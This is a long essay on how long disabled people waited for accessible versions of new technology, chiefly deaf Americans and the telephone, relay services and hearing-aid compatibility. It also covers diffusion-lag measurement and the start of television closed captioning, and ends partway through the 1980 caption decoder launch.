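# How long disabled people waited for accessible versions of new technology, and what that suggests about who gains from AI and when

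## Measuring the delay between a technology and its accessible version

New communication technologies have usually reached disabled people later than everyone else, but the delay has varied widely. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876. Deaf Americans had no practical way to hold a conversation over it until 1964, 88 years later, when the deaf physicist Robert Weitbrecht linked teletypewriters, machines that send typed text, over an ordinary phone line. Apple began selling the iPhone in 2007 with a flat glass screen that blind people could not operate by feel. The 2009 model, released two years later, had a built-in screen reader, software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille.

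If the delays between technologies and their accessible versions follow a pattern, that pattern may help predict when disabled people will gain from advanced AI. But the delays may have little in common. Finding out requires a measure that works the same way for a telephone and a chatbot, which takes more than subtracting one date from another.

### Five milestones

An accessible version is a form of a technology that people with a given disability can use without another person's help. An operator whom the phone company supplies is part of the service; a hearing daughter who makes the calls is help. Five dates mark a technology's progress:

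1. First public sale: ordinary customers can buy the technology or subscribe to it.
2. First accessible version: people with a given disability can use some form of it unaided.
3. General access: companies offer an accessible version across the country at an ordinary price.
4. Legal duty in force: a law obliges companies to provide access.
5. Parity: disabled and nondisabled people of similar ages and incomes use the technology at the same rate.

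The availability lag and the general-access lag both start at a technology's first public sale, but the first ends when an accessible version appears and the second when access is general. The general-access lag can be far longer, because an expensive device that a few hundred people own ends the availability lag but does little for anyone else. Simpson (2009), in *Inclusive Information and Communication Technologies for People with Disabilities*, warns against leaving disabled people with last year's donated models or clumsy, expensive workarounds.

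Of the five dates, the legal one is harder to pin down than it looks. Simpson lists three US laws on telephone access: one on hearing-aid compatibility (1988), one on relay services, in which an operator passes messages between a deaf caller and a hearing one (1990), and one on accessible phones and phone services (1996). Counted from 1876, the wait for a legal duty is 112, 114 or 120 years. These counts end when Congress passed each law, but Congress gave phone companies until 1993 to provide relay service everywhere.

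The delay for a single technology can also differ from one group of users to another. The telephone shut out deaf people but gave most blind people little trouble. Simpson charts access needs, among them vision, hearing, fine motor control and low income, against four kinds of technology (telephones, television, the internet and other electronic equipment), and marks every combination as one where someone has to provide access. Access can also be lost. When manufacturers replace mechanical switches with on-screen menus, a blind person who could work the old controls may be unable to work the new ones. This starts a new delay that the original dates do not cover.

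### Where the clock starts

The choice of starting date hardly affects the telephone's delay, because a year or two is a small part of 88 years, but it greatly affects the iPhone's. The iPhone's screen reader arrived in 2009, two years after the phone's release in 2007 but 26 years after commercial cellular service opened in the United States in 1983. The two-year figure covers one product, while the 26-year figure covers a whole family of products, some of which blind people could already use in part. AI has the same problem on a smaller scale. A delay counted from the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is about two years shorter than one counted from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, and two years could be most of the delay.

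Economists who study diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population, measure the delay from an even earlier point. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) defines the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. It estimates an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Comin and Hobijn infer each adoption date from the shape of the country's usage curve, which climbs steeply soon after a technology arrives and flattens over time. For steam and motor ships, their 2008 draft estimates adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, compared with 1788 for the first American steamboat patent.

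Their lags also shortened over time. Half of the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. A technology invented ten years after another reached countries 4.3 years faster on average, and this rate of decline was almost the same before and after 1950. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the estimates to 31 technologies and finds average lags ranging from 117 years for spinning spindles to 2 years for 4G mobile networks.

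If everything now spreads faster, accessible versions should arrive sooner even where companies care no more about access than they used to. If delays shrink by 4.3 years per decade, a technology 131 years younger than the telephone would have a delay about 56 years shorter. The delay for accessible versions fell by 86 years between the telephone and the iPhone. The comparison is loose because the first figure is about countries and the second is about groups of people, but it suggests that the general speed-up could account for much of the improvement, though not all of it.

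The relative lag corrects for this by dividing the availability lag by the number of years the technology took to reach half of the population. A ten-year wait for a technology that took forty years to reach half the population gives 0.25, while a two-year wait for one that took four years gives 0.5, so the two-year wait was longer relative to how fast the technology spread. A value above 1 means the accessible version appeared after half the population already had the technology. The telephone's value for deaf Americans is above 1, since well over half of American households had a phone by 1964.

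### Why a lag in years differs from a gap in points

Lags compare dates. Surveys mostly produce something else, the use gap: the difference, in percentage points, between disabled and nondisabled people's rates of use at one date. Converting one into the other takes a model of how use spreads, and the usual model is the S-shaped logistic curve. The formula that Fink and colleagues give amounts to

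p(t) = c / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where p is the share of people using the technology in year t, r is the growth rate, m is the year in which use reaches half of its final level, and c is that final level.

Suppose that both groups end at 100%, that r is 0.3 a year for both, and that disabled people's curve runs exactly five years behind. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), each curve is a straight line with slope r, so a five-year delay lowers the disabled group's log-odds by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 in every year. When nondisabled people are at 50%, their log-odds are 0, so disabled people's are −1.5, which corresponds to 18%. When nondisabled people are at 90%, their log-odds are 2.2, so disabled people's are 0.7, which corresponds to 67%.

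| Nondisabled people | Disabled people, five years behind | Gap in points | Disabled people, same delay, levelling off at 70% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8 | 2% | 8 |
| 50% | 18% | 32 | 13% | 37 |
| 90% | 67% | 23 | 47% | 43 |
| 99% | 96% | 3 | 67% | 32 |

In the first three columns, the delay is five years in every row, but the gap grows from 8 points to 32, then shrinks to 23 and 3. It peaks at 36 points, when nondisabled people are at 68% and disabled people at 32%. Because the gap widens and then narrows even when the delay is constant, its direction is weak evidence of whether disabled people are falling further behind or accessibility is improving.

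The last two columns differ only in that disabled people's use levels off at 70%, perhaps because the accessible version suits only some of them or costs too much for the rest. The gap between disabled and nondisabled people rises to about 47 points, then shrinks to 30 and stays there. The delay in years, by contrast, keeps growing. Disabled people reach 50% about 8 years after nondisabled people did, and 60% nearly 10 years after. They never reach 70%, so the delay at that level never ends. A history that recorded only the date of the first accessible version would show a short delay and miss both the lasting gap and the growing delay.

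Something similar has happened between countries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separate late arrival of a technology, which shifts its diffusion curve sideways, from lower use after it arrives, which shifts the curve down. Across 25 technologies, poor countries' adoption lags converged on those of rich countries, but their intensity of use fell further behind. On average, non-Western countries used the technologies 47% as intensively as Western ones. Intensity includes both how many people adopt a technology and how much each of them uses it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies stop following the logistic curve when intensity is included, so the worked example holds only for the share of people who use a technology at all.

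### Comparing at the same level of use

The example also shows why data from a single date can mislead. Suppose two technologies each have a five-year delay for disabled people, and on the survey date 90% of nondisabled people use the older one and 50% use the newer one. The survey would find a gap of 23 points for the older technology and 32 for the newer, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the newer one serves disabled people worse.

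Watanabe argues in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) that comparing technologies by years since launch mixes how fast a technology spreads with how unequal its spread is at a given level of use. Watanabe instead compares the education gap in generative AI use in 16 European countries with the gap in internet use there in the year when overall use was similar. Other differences remain after this matching, as Watanabe notes, such as the age structure of the population.

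The speed of adoption still affects the gap after matching. If the growth rate doubles to 0.6 and the delay stays at five years, only 5% of disabled people use the technology when 50% of nondisabled people do, a gap of 45 points instead of 32. The gap at a given level of use depends on the growth rate multiplied by the delay. This is the main argument for the relative lag. A technology that spreads twice as fast as another reaches half the population in half the time, if both start from the same small share of users, so in this simple model equal relative lags produce equal gaps at equal levels of use.

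A comparison at the same date is still necessary because it measures what disabled people are going without now. Someone who cannot fill in an online job application is no better off if the gap is normal for this stage.

### Who counts as disabled

Diffusion research would predict that disabled people use new technology less than others do, even if the technology itself had no barriers. The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* first appeared in 1962, found that earlier adopters tend to have more formal education and higher social status than later ones. Disabled Americans differ from other Americans in both respects. *Americans living with disability and their technology profile* (Fox, 2011) reports on a 2010 telephone survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Among disabled adults, 61% had a high school education or less, against 40% of other adults;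 46% lived on $30,000 a year or less, against 26%; and 58% were 50 or older, against 36%. Internet use was 54% among disabled adults and 81% among other adults.

The share of adults counted as disabled depends on the questions a survey asks. In 2010, Pew asked six, about hearing, seeing, concentrating, walking, dressing and doing errands alone, and 27% of adults said yes to at least one. In 2021, Pew asked only whether a "disability, handicap, or chronic disease" kept the person from taking full part in work, school or housework, and 18% said yes, as Perrin and Atske (2021) report in *Americans with disabilities less likely than those without to own some digital devices*. In that survey, 72% of disabled adults owned a smartphone, compared with 88% of other adults, and 62% owned a computer, compared with 81%. Comparing these gaps with those of 2010 wouldn't show a trend, because the two surveys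 counted different groups of people as disabled. Pew ran the 2021 survey by phone, and Perrin and Atske say that it probably reached too few people who are deaf or have difficulty speaking.

Government statistics vary more. The Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington (CEPR, 2024) finds that the share of adults counted as disabled ranges from under 10% to over 40% across US government surveys. Many agencies use six yes-or-no questions like Pew's. Others use the Washington Group Short Set, six questions about how much difficulty a person has. One federal health survey using that set produced the highest total when analysts counted people who answered "some difficulty", and the lowest when they counted only those who answered "a lot" or "can't do at all". Three surveys using the same yes-or-no questions also produced different totals.

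The definition of disability affects the size of the gap as well as the number of people counted. Agence Europe's *According to Eurostat, internet use varies according to degree of disability* (2025) reports that 82.3% of people with severe disabilities in the European Union use the internet, compared with 89.0% of those with moderate disabilities and 95.2% of everyone else. The gap is therefore about 13 points if only severe disability is counted and about 6 if only moderate disability is. Surveys of AI use have the same problem. A 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) included chronic and mental health conditions in the disabled group, and chronic conditions were the most common type (30.2%), ahead of blindness and low vision (21.2%).

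### Age and income

Age is the largest confounder when comparing technology use between disabled and non-disabled people. In the EU in 2024, 7.1% of people aged 16 to 24 reported a disability, compared with 72.3% of those aged 85 and over, according to EPR's *Nearly a Quarter of People Aged 16 and Over in the EU*. Older people also use new technology less, whether or not they are disabled.

*Internet Access & Telehealth Usage by Age, Disability, and Race/Ethnicity* (2023), from the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap in internet access age explains. Among white Americans in 2021, 30.8% of disabled people and 18.2% of nondisabled people had no internet at home, a gap of about 13 points. The gap was 6 points among those under 65 (23% against 17%) and 14 points among those over 65 (37% against 23%). These figures imply that people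 over 65 made up about 56% of the disabled group and 20% of the nondisabled group. If the disabled group had the same age mix as the nondisabled group, the gap would be about 8 points, so age explains about 5 of the 13 points. The rest is a difference between disabled and nondisabled people in the same broad age band.

Statistical controls shrink the gaps further but don't always remove them. Fox found that disability still lowered the likelihood of having internet access after adjusting for age, education and income. *Lingering Inequalities in the Information Age* (Lawson, Avila-Acosta and colleagues, 2025) found raw gaps in internet access across eight southeastern US states, from about 8 points in Florida to 13 in Mississippi. Its model put the gap between disabled and nondisabled white men at 2.2 points. The paper does not list the model's controls, so it is hard to say what accounts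 for the difference. The data also record whether anyone in the household has internet access, so a disabled man whose wife is online counts as connected.

Adjusting for income is debatable because income, unlike age, may depend on whether technology is accessible. CEPR reports that 34.6% of disabled Americans aged 16 to 64 had jobs, against 74.1% of others. If inaccessible technology keeps some disabled people out of work, comparing people with equal incomes hides part of the harm. Parity as defined above, at similar ages and incomes, isolates the barriers that remain after accounting for both, so the unadjusted gap should be shown beside it.

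The choice of activity to measure matters too. Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj (2023), in *Digital Divide*, used a 2020 survey of 17,409 Canadians to study four successive steps: using the internet, using email, banking online and paying digitally. Disabled people were at the greatest disadvantage in paying digitally, which would have been missed if the survey had covered only internet use.

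## The telephone and deaf users, 1876 to 1993

Alexander Graham Bell taught deaf children, and both his mother and his wife were deaf. Strauss (2006), in *A New Civil Right*, traces his experiments to an interest in helping people with hearing loss communicate. But the telephone left deaf people dependent on hearing neighbours, relatives and sometimes their own children to make calls for them. Strauss is the main historian of what followed and also took part in it, as a lawyer who campaigned for telephone access in the 1980s and later worked at the FCC, the US telephone regulator.

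Text could be sent by wire before Bell patented the telephone in 1876. In 1874, Émile Baudot devised a telegraph code that represents each character by five on-or-off pulses, and telegraph companies and news agencies later ran teletypewriters on it. SMECC's *Timeline*, a chronology from a museum in Arizona, also lists two early attempts at writing by telephone: Elisha Gray's Telautograph, an electric writing machine shown at the Chicago World's Fair in 1893, and William Shaw's "Talkless Telephone" of 1912. Neither led to a service that deaf people could use from home, which required an affordable machine and a way to connect it to an ordinary phone line.

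### The coupler and the AT&T rule

In the 1960s companies began replacing their Baudot teletypewriters with machines that used ASCII, a faster code with more characters, and the old ones became scrap. Robert Weitbrecht got hold of a discarded machine from James Marsters, a deaf orthodontist, and in 1964 built an acoustic coupler to connect it to a telephone. A text call worked like this:

1. The caller dials an ordinary number. At the other end, a flashing light takes the place of the bell.
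2. Both people lay their telephone handsets on their couplers. Each coupler has a small loudspeaker facing the mouthpiece and a microphone facing the earpiece.
3. The caller presses a key. The teletypewriter produces the five pulses for that letter, and the coupler turns them into tones, one pitch for "on" and another for "off".
4. The line carries the tones as it would carry a voice. The second coupler turns them back into pulses, and the second teletypewriter prints the letter.
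5. Only one person can type at a time, so the caller types GA ("go ahead") to hand over the turn and SK to end the call.

The design required no change to the telephone or the network. Weitbrecht called Marsters from Redwood City to Pasadena in 1964, and in 1965 the two made the first transcontinental text call, between New York and California. With Andrew Saks, who also had a hearing loss and provided money, they began building couplers for sale.

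Few people wanted a teletypewriter at first. The machine weighed between 75 and 200 pounds, stood nearly four feet high and cost several hundred dollars, and its keys often stuck. Owners could use it to call only people who also had one, and at the end of 1966 there were 18 in the country.

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, made it harder for deaf people to use the telephone. Its terms of service barred customers from attaching any equipment the company had not supplied, "whether physically, by induction or otherwise". AT&T argued that it could not maintain or improve the network if customers connected other firms' devices. For about four years it was reluctant to release its obsolete teletypewriters to deaf customers. It steered them towards Data-Phone, a business data service it started in 1968, but would not lower the price to one they could afford.

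The FCC struck down the rule in June 1968, in a case unrelated to deaf people. Carter Electronics, a Dallas company, made the Carterfone, a device for linking private mobile radios to the telephone network. AT&T refused to allow it, and Carter complained to the FCC. The FCC found AT&T's policy "unreasonable" and "unduly discriminatory", and ruled that customers could connect equipment that did no harm to the network or to other users. AT&T and other companies then began donating surplus machines, AT&T by the hundred.

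### How many people had one

Donated teletypewriters usually arrived dirty and broken. In 1968 volunteers, many of them deaf, formed Teletypewriters for the Deaf to collect, rewire and deliver them. AT&T had already given away about 600 machines that February, but only 174 were in use nationwide at the end of the year, which suggests that by then the repair work was limiting use as much as supply was. SMECC gives counts for the end of most years, and Strauss gives a few from other dates.

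| Year | Teletypewriters in use at year end (SMECC) | Other estimates (Strauss) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 18 | 18 |
| 1967 | | under 50 |
| 1968 | 174 | |
| 1970 | 900 | |
| 1972 | 2,500 | about 2,500 |
| 1974 | 4,800 | |
| 1975 | 10,000 | |
| 1976 | 20,000 | |
| 1977 | 35,000 | 27,000 (February) |
| 1982 | 180,000 | |
| 1984 | | 40,000 to 100,000 |

Meanwhile, nearly everyone else had a telephone. Roughly four in five American households had one in 1960, and more than nine in ten did by 1980. In 1967 the country had 100 million telephones, or about two million for every teletypewriter.

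The figures for the 1980s conflict. Strauss's higher estimate for 1984 comes from a federal accessibility board. The lower one, 40,000, comes from Teletypewriters for the Deaf, which thought the board's number was too high. But 40,000 looks too low. There were already 35,000 machines in 1977, one manufacturer was selling 1,200 a month by 1980, and California alone gave away 12,092 in a year. Unless owners had scrapped most of the heavy early models, the total must have passed 40,000 well before 1984. Even SMECC's figure of 180,000 would mean only about one machine for every 900 of the 170 million telephone users that campaigners counted around 1980.

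Congress's auditors reported in 1978 that teletypewriters served less than 1% of deaf Americans. About 35,000 machines were in use, so the auditors must have counted more than 3.5 million people as deaf, including many with milder hearing loss who could manage an amplified voice call. The share served was higher among people who could not use a voice telephone at all, though still small.

### What a text call cost

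According to Strauss's *Access to Telecommunications Technology by Americans with Disabilities* (2007), teletypewriters transmitted 60 words a minute, while people speak 150 to 180. Long-distance calls were priced by the minute, so the same words took 2.5 to 3 times as long to type as to say and cost 2.5 to 3 times as much.

Real calls were slower than the machine's top speed of 60 words a minute because keys jammed and many callers could not type that fast, especially those whose first language was American Sign Language. According to Strauss's 2006 history, an average text call took three to four times as long as a spoken one. Lawyers at the National Center for Law and the Deaf, at Gallaudet College in Washington, tested this by calling the White House with the same question, once by text and once by voice. The text call took three times as long. In 1973 the first text call from Honolulu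 to the mainland cost $15 for fifty lines.

The lawyers argued that regulators should price a call by its value to the customer. Telephone companies already charged rural customers no more than city customers for basic service, although rural lines cost more to run. In July 1977 New York's regulator took 25% off the phone bills of certified deaf people, and in December Connecticut's took 75% off text calls at long-distance rates. (SMECC dates Connecticut's discount to 1979, but Strauss cites the regulator's decision of 16 December 1977.)

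If a text call takes *k* times as long as a voice call and is discounted by a fraction *d*, it costs *k*(1 − *d*) times as much. The table applies this formula to the two state discounts and to a daytime discount that AT&T suggested to the FCC in 1980.

| Discount | Text takes 2.5 times as long | 3 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| New York, 25% | 1.88 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
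| AT&T's 1980 suggestion, 35% | 1.63 | 1.95 | 2.60 |
| Connecticut, 75% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

With New York's discount, deaf callers still paid about twice as much as hearing callers for the same words, and three times as much if the typing was slow. Connecticut's discount made text cheaper than speech at the machine's full speed, and the same price for someone who took four times as long. According to Strauss, the lawyers argued that a call three times as long should get a third off, but it would still have cost twice as much. For a call *k* times as long, equal cost requires a discount of 1 − 1/*k*, which is two thirds when *k* is 3.

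Connecticut's regulator thought the discount was affordable because deaf customers would probably call only when they had to. Other states followed. Nine had discounts by March 1980 and 36 by August 1981. That month AT&T, which for years had called such discounts a form of social assistance, proposed its own for calls between states. Within a few years all but three states had discounts of their own.

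### Who paid for the machines

A discount on calls did not help deaf people who could not afford a teletypewriter. A reconditioned one cost $200 to $250 in 1973, plus repairs and paper, while a hearing customer leased a telephone for a few dollars a month with maintenance included. The lighter electronic models of the later 1970s cost $600 to $1,000. In a 1977 letter to the FCC, a congressman put the average deaf person's income at 62 to 76% of the national average.

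In 1979 California and South Dakota became the first states to give teletypewriters to deaf residents. California charged every telephone subscriber up to 15 cents a month to fund its scheme. The fund took in $20 million in its first year and spent $11 million on 12,092 teletypewriters and 10,993 signalling devices, such as flashing lights. The state gave out about a third as many teletypewriters that year as had been in use nationwide two years before its law passed. A manufacturer, Specialized Systems, had first proposed the law to create demand for its own model. The state then required machines that could handle both the Baudot and ASCII codes, which ruled that model out.

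By then some local telephone companies were also renting out teletypewriters cheaply and using income from ordinary phone bills to cover the loss. The FCC put this at risk in 1980, when it barred AT&T from subsidising equipment with its income from telephone service, because the subsidy let AT&T undercut other manufacturers. Congress responded with the Telecommunications for the Disabled Act of 1982, the first federal law on telephone access for disabled people. It let states keep the subsidy for special equipment but did not require them to.

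A court settlement split AT&T from its local companies in January 1984, and AT&T moved its special equipment into a separate business and asked state regulators to stop controlling the prices. Thirty states had agreed by 1985. Customers who had rented a portable teletypewriter for $13 a month now had to buy one for $419.96, about 32 months' rent. An amplified handset that had rented for 65 cents a month now cost $34.95 to buy. By the end of the 1980s about half the states were distributing equipment through their own programmes, but what a deaf person paid still depended on where they lived.

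### Hearing aids: access gained and lost

Many people with hearing aids were losing access to the telephone while deaf people were slowly gaining it. A hearing aid's microphone can pick up sound from the earpiece, but this often lets in background noise and causes feedback. Some hearing aids can instead use a telecoil, a small coil of wire inside the aid that picks up the magnetic field of the telephone's receiver. The aid turns this signal back into sound while the microphone is off. In the 1960s most American telephones gave off a strong enough field for this to work.

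AT&T had never intended hearing aids to use the receiver's magnetic field. The field was a by-product of the receiver's design, and the company's rules on attachments technically forbade using it. When AT&T developed a cheaper receiver that could better withstand abuse at payphones and fit a new compact handset, it paid little attention to the weaker field the new receiver produced. In 1966 it told hearing-aid manufacturers about the change and asked them to look for another way to connect. About half of American hearing aids already had telecoils, and the manufacturers refused to give them up.

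By the early 1970s people were finding telephones that no longer worked with their hearing aids. David and Reba Saks, an older couple living near Baltimore, founded the Organization for Use of the Telephone in 1973 to demand that every phone work with every hearing aid. Access came back in stages:

- In 1974 AT&T agreed to restore the field on its payphones and to supply compatible handsets on request. Its engineers had found a way to fit a small extra coil into the new receiver, and the company began installing it in 1975. GTE, the other large manufacturer, followed in 1976.
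- The 1982 Act required compatibility in "essential" telephones, which meant coin phones, emergency phones and phones that people with hearing aids often needed. It also required labels on the packaging.
- The Hearing Aid Compatibility Act of 1988 extended the requirement to wired telephones generally.
- In 1995 the FCC was still convening a committee to negotiate rules for wired phones in workplaces.

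A general requirement came in 1988, 22 years after AT&T's warning, and incompatible phones stayed in offices and hotels after that. Avoiding this would have cost little. At hearings in 1980, David Saks estimated that 4 million of the 20 million handsets made each year lacked the coil and that adding it would cost 50 cents each. The total would be $2 million a year, or just over one cent for each of 170 million telephone users.

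The industry's main objection was that telephone technology would change. AT&T said that a legal requirement would tie handsets to 1950s technology, and a manufacturers' witness predicted that magnetic coupling would disappear within twenty years. AT&T also offered a strap-on adapter that turned sound into a magnetic signal, but people with arthritis struggled to attach it, and its price rose from $7.50 to between $30 and $47. Industry representatives wrote the narrower 1982 wording in a matter of hours, after a Senate aide told them that Saks's version would pass unless they produced an alternative within three days. Their wording also left out mobile phones, where the same problem later recurred.

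### Relay calls

A teletypewriter still could not reach a hearing person who didn't have one. Relay service solved this by putting an operator between the two callers:

1. The deaf caller uses a teletypewriter to call a relay centre and types the number they want.
2. An operator at the centre rings that number by voice.
3. The deaf caller types a message, and the operator reads it aloud.
4. The hearing person answers, and the operator types the reply back.

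A hearing person could also start a relay call by ringing the relay centre. Relay calls took even longer than direct text calls because every sentence had to be both spoken and typed.

Andrew Saks suggested a relay service in 1965, and he and Marsters arranged services with two Californian companies, but these cost customers $65 to $100 a month and soon closed. In 1969 Paul Taylor, a deaf engineer in St Louis, signed up twenty families at $2 a month for a service run by a local family. It closed after six months because its income couldn't cover the demand. Volunteers and charities then ran relay centres across the country, raising money through church bazaars, bake sales and, in one case, a dance marathon. The first statewide, round-the-clock service opened in Connecticut in 1974, at first in the founders' home.

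California had a large unmet demand for relay service. The state used a surplus in its equipment fund to pay for a round-the-clock service, which AT&T opened on 1 January 1987 with 123 operators. The planners expected 50,000 calls a month, but there were 87,511 in the first month and more than 179,000 a month by the end of the year. Requests for free teletypewriters also rose. Over the first seven months of relay service, the number that California distributed grew by an average of 12%, about double the earlier rate, presumably because a machine that could reach anyone with a telephone was far more useful than one that could reach only other teletypewriters.

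Elsewhere the service was often poor. Kansas ran its relay only during weekday office hours. New Hampshire allowed five calls a day. Massachusetts cut off personal calls after ten minutes, and Wisconsin let operators end long social calls. Taylor told a Senate hearing in 1989 that in many states as many as twenty relay calls went unanswered for each one that got through. Most states also refused to connect calls to other states, arguing that their own telephone customers should not pay for them.

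The argument over a national relay service was mainly about who should pay. Telephone companies accepted that relay was useful but said it was a welfare programme that taxpayers should fund. Deaf campaigners replied that every relay call had a hearing person on one end, and that telephone customers should share the cost, as they already did for rural lines. They also feared that legislators could cut a service that depended on annual budgets. New York spread its relay costs across all telephone bills at a modest 12 cents a month. U.S. West, one of the regional companies created from AT&T, won support in the Senate for a federally funded relay corporation. Campaigners warned that deaf people would withdraw their backing for the whole Americans with Disabilities Act, and the senators' staff gave way.

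Title IV of the Americans with Disabilities Act, signed on 26 July 1990, made telephone companies responsible for providing relay service, even if someone else ran it. The service had to be "functionally equivalent" to a voice call, run around the clock, keep calls fully confidential and set no limit on their number, length or subject. Supporters had wanted a two-year deadline, but industry lobbying extended it to three years. The FCC issued its operating rules in July 1991 but did not decide how to pay for calls between states. By then forty states had relay systems, and only half of those would carry interstate calls in both directions. In February 1993 the FCC decided to create a fund that every interstate carrier would pay into, and it settled the details that July, when the obligation took full effect.

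The telephone's general-access lag for deaf Americans was therefore 117 years, 29 years longer than its availability lag. This figure understates the delay because it leaves out the price of a teletypewriter in states without an equipment programme. It also leaves out automated menus ("press 1 for..."), which were spreading fast. A House committee report excluded these menus from the 1990 requirement because the industry said that relay operators could not keep up, and the FCC did not require relay centres to handle them until more than a decade later.

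Researchers at Gallaudet told the FCC in 1987 that a state-supported Swedish relay service had been running for five years and handled every kind of call, including calls from abroad and from ships at sea. It therefore began in about 1982, five years before California's and eleven before nationwide service in the United States. Sweden's technology was no newer, so the American delay in the 1980s must have had another cause, most likely the dispute over who should pay.

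### What held access back

AT&T's ban on attachments, the most obvious explanation for the wait, can directly account for only the four years between the coupler and the Carterfone ruling. The surge after 1968 is hard to attribute to the ruling, because the volunteers organised in the same year and AT&T's first large donation came before it. The ban may have done more harm earlier, by discouraging anyone from designing a text telephone that AT&T could refuse to connect. Strauss's account mentions no device for deaf people that AT&T rejected in those decades, though AT&T did try to keep out other companies' attachments, and lost a case in the 1950s over the Hush-A-Phone, which clipped onto a telephone's mouthpiece.

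AT&T's own choices probably mattered more than its rules. From the 1930s its engineers designed hearing aids, amplifiers and an artificial larynx, so the company had the expertise and some interest in disabled customers. It also ran teletypewriters for businesses throughout this period. But it never combined that expertise with its teletypewriters to make an affordable text telephone, and three people with hearing loss built one from scrap equipment. The monopoly also helped deaf customers once companies began renting out teletypewriters, because a single company could spread the cost over everyone's phone bills. Prices jumped when that ended. Later access laws rested on the argument that markets serve small, poorer groups badly.

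Price and the small number of other users explain most of the teletypewriter's slow spread between 1964 and the 1980s. People hesitated to spend hundreds of dollars on a machine that reached almost nobody, and because few people bought one, it continued to reach almost nobody. Volunteers helped by supplying cheap machines, and the number in use doubled in both 1975 and 1976. But they could repair only as many as their spare time allowed, and they could not give deaf people a way to ring a bank or a doctor that had no teletypewriter. Doing that at scale took public money.

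Universal service, the principle that everyone should have a telephone at a reasonable price, had been in federal law since the Communications Act of 1934, but it did nothing for deaf people for more than forty years. The FCC did not install its own teletypewriter until December 1976. After the National Center for Law and the Deaf petitioned it in 1977, the FCC opened an inquiry into telephone access, which it closed in 1983 without issuing a final rule. The 1934 law was useful mainly as an argument, which Congress accepted in 1982 when it allowed the subsidies to continue.

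The 1990 Act was different because it specified who had to provide the service and by when. Relay service already existed, with formal programmes in seventeen states when the House took up the bill in 1989. The coming deadline and California's example probably both contributed to the increase to forty by 1991. But states had not managed by themselves to provide a service without rationing that worked across state lines, and for interstate calls they were waiting for the FCC to decide who would pay.

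## Television captions, 1972 to the streaming era

Silent films suited deaf audiences because printed cards carried the dialogue. After sound arrived in 1927, the studios dropped the cards, and deaf people lost an entertainment they had shared with everyone else. Strauss describes how they got part of it back in *Captioning Is Launched*, a chapter of the same history that covers the telephone. In the late 1940s Emerson Romero, a deaf man who had acted in silent films, began splicing subtitles between the frames of newer films. In 1949 a Belgian company found a way to etch captions onto the film itself, and the heads of two American schools for the deaf used the method to caption Hollywood films for schools. In 1958 Congress turned this into a federal programme, which opened the next year with $78,000.

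Television then shut deaf people out on a larger scale. RCA began selling sets in the United States in 1939, and by the mid-1950s more than half of American households had one. Broadcasters could have printed captions on the picture, but they opposed doing so because they feared losing hearing viewers and didn't want to alter the artistic content of their shows.

### Open captions, then closed ones

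The first captions on American television were open, so every viewer saw them. Boston's public station, WGBH, added them to repeats of *The French Chef*, Julia Child's cookery programme, from 6 August 1972. Malcolm Norwood, a deaf official at the federal Office of Education, arranged the funding. In January 1973 the station captioned President Nixon's second inaugural address in the six hours between the ceremony and an evening repeat. That December it began showing ABC's evening news with captions, several hours after hearing people had watched it. More than 190 public stations eventually carried this version.

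The commercial networks did not follow. There was little evidence on how hearing viewers would react, and people drew opposite conclusions from it. In a 1970 study for the government, 10% of a hearing audience disliked the captions on Disney films. Strauss takes this to mean that most viewers would have put up with them. Stark reports in *An Interview with Dr. Malcolm J. Norwood* that Norwood also cited 10%, but as the reason for a system whose captions hearing people would not see.

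Closed captioning hides the text in the broadcast signal until a decoder displays it. NIST, the US standards agency, dates the first experimental transmissions to 1971, when its predecessor and ABC captioned an episode of *The Mod Squad* for a conference. PBS, the public television network, began developing the method in 1972 and asked the FCC in 1975 to reserve part of the signal for it. The commercial networks objected that the technology was not ready, which delayed the decision by nearly a year. In December 1976 the FCC reserved the space but did not require broadcasters to use it.

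Closed captions also moved part of the cost to deaf viewers, who had to buy a decoder to see them. Open captions were free to anyone with a television.

### How line 21 carries text

An American analogue television drew 30 pictures a second, each made of 525 lines, in two passes from top to bottom. At the start of each pass came 21 lines without any picture, which gave the beam time to return to the top of the screen. The last of them, line 21, had room for a code that viewers could not see. Captions travelled in it like this:

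1. A captioner types the words and adds codes that set where and when they appear.
2. An encoder turns each character into eight bits, seven that identify it and one that helps to detect errors. It puts two characters into line 21 of every picture.
3. The decoder in the viewer's home reads line 21 and stores the text in its memory.
4. When a display code arrives, the decoder draws the letters over the picture, usually in white on a black background.

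Line 21 carried two characters per picture at 30 pictures a second, or 60 characters (480 bits) a second. Someone speaking 180 words a minute produces about 18 characters a second, counting spaces. Line 21 could therefore carry more than three times as much text as speech needs, which left room for the positioning codes and later for captions in a second language.

Prerecorded programmes usually have pop-up captions, which appear whole and then vanish, while live captions roll up the screen a line at a time. Live captioning became possible in 1982, after engineers linked a court reporter's shorthand machine to a small computer that turned shorthand into English. The Academy Awards were captioned live that April, and by October ABC was captioning its evening news live. Until then, deaf viewers had waited hours for a captioned repeat of the news.

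### The decoder stalemate

Sears put two caption decoders on sale on 15 March 1980. One cost $249 and plugged into an existing television, and the other was built into a 19-inch colour set that cost about $500. ABC, NBC and PBS began closed captioning that week and had agreed to supply about 22 hours a week between them. Congress had put $6 million into a new non-profit, the National Captioning Institute, to make the captions, and expected decoder sales and network fees to fund it after a few years.

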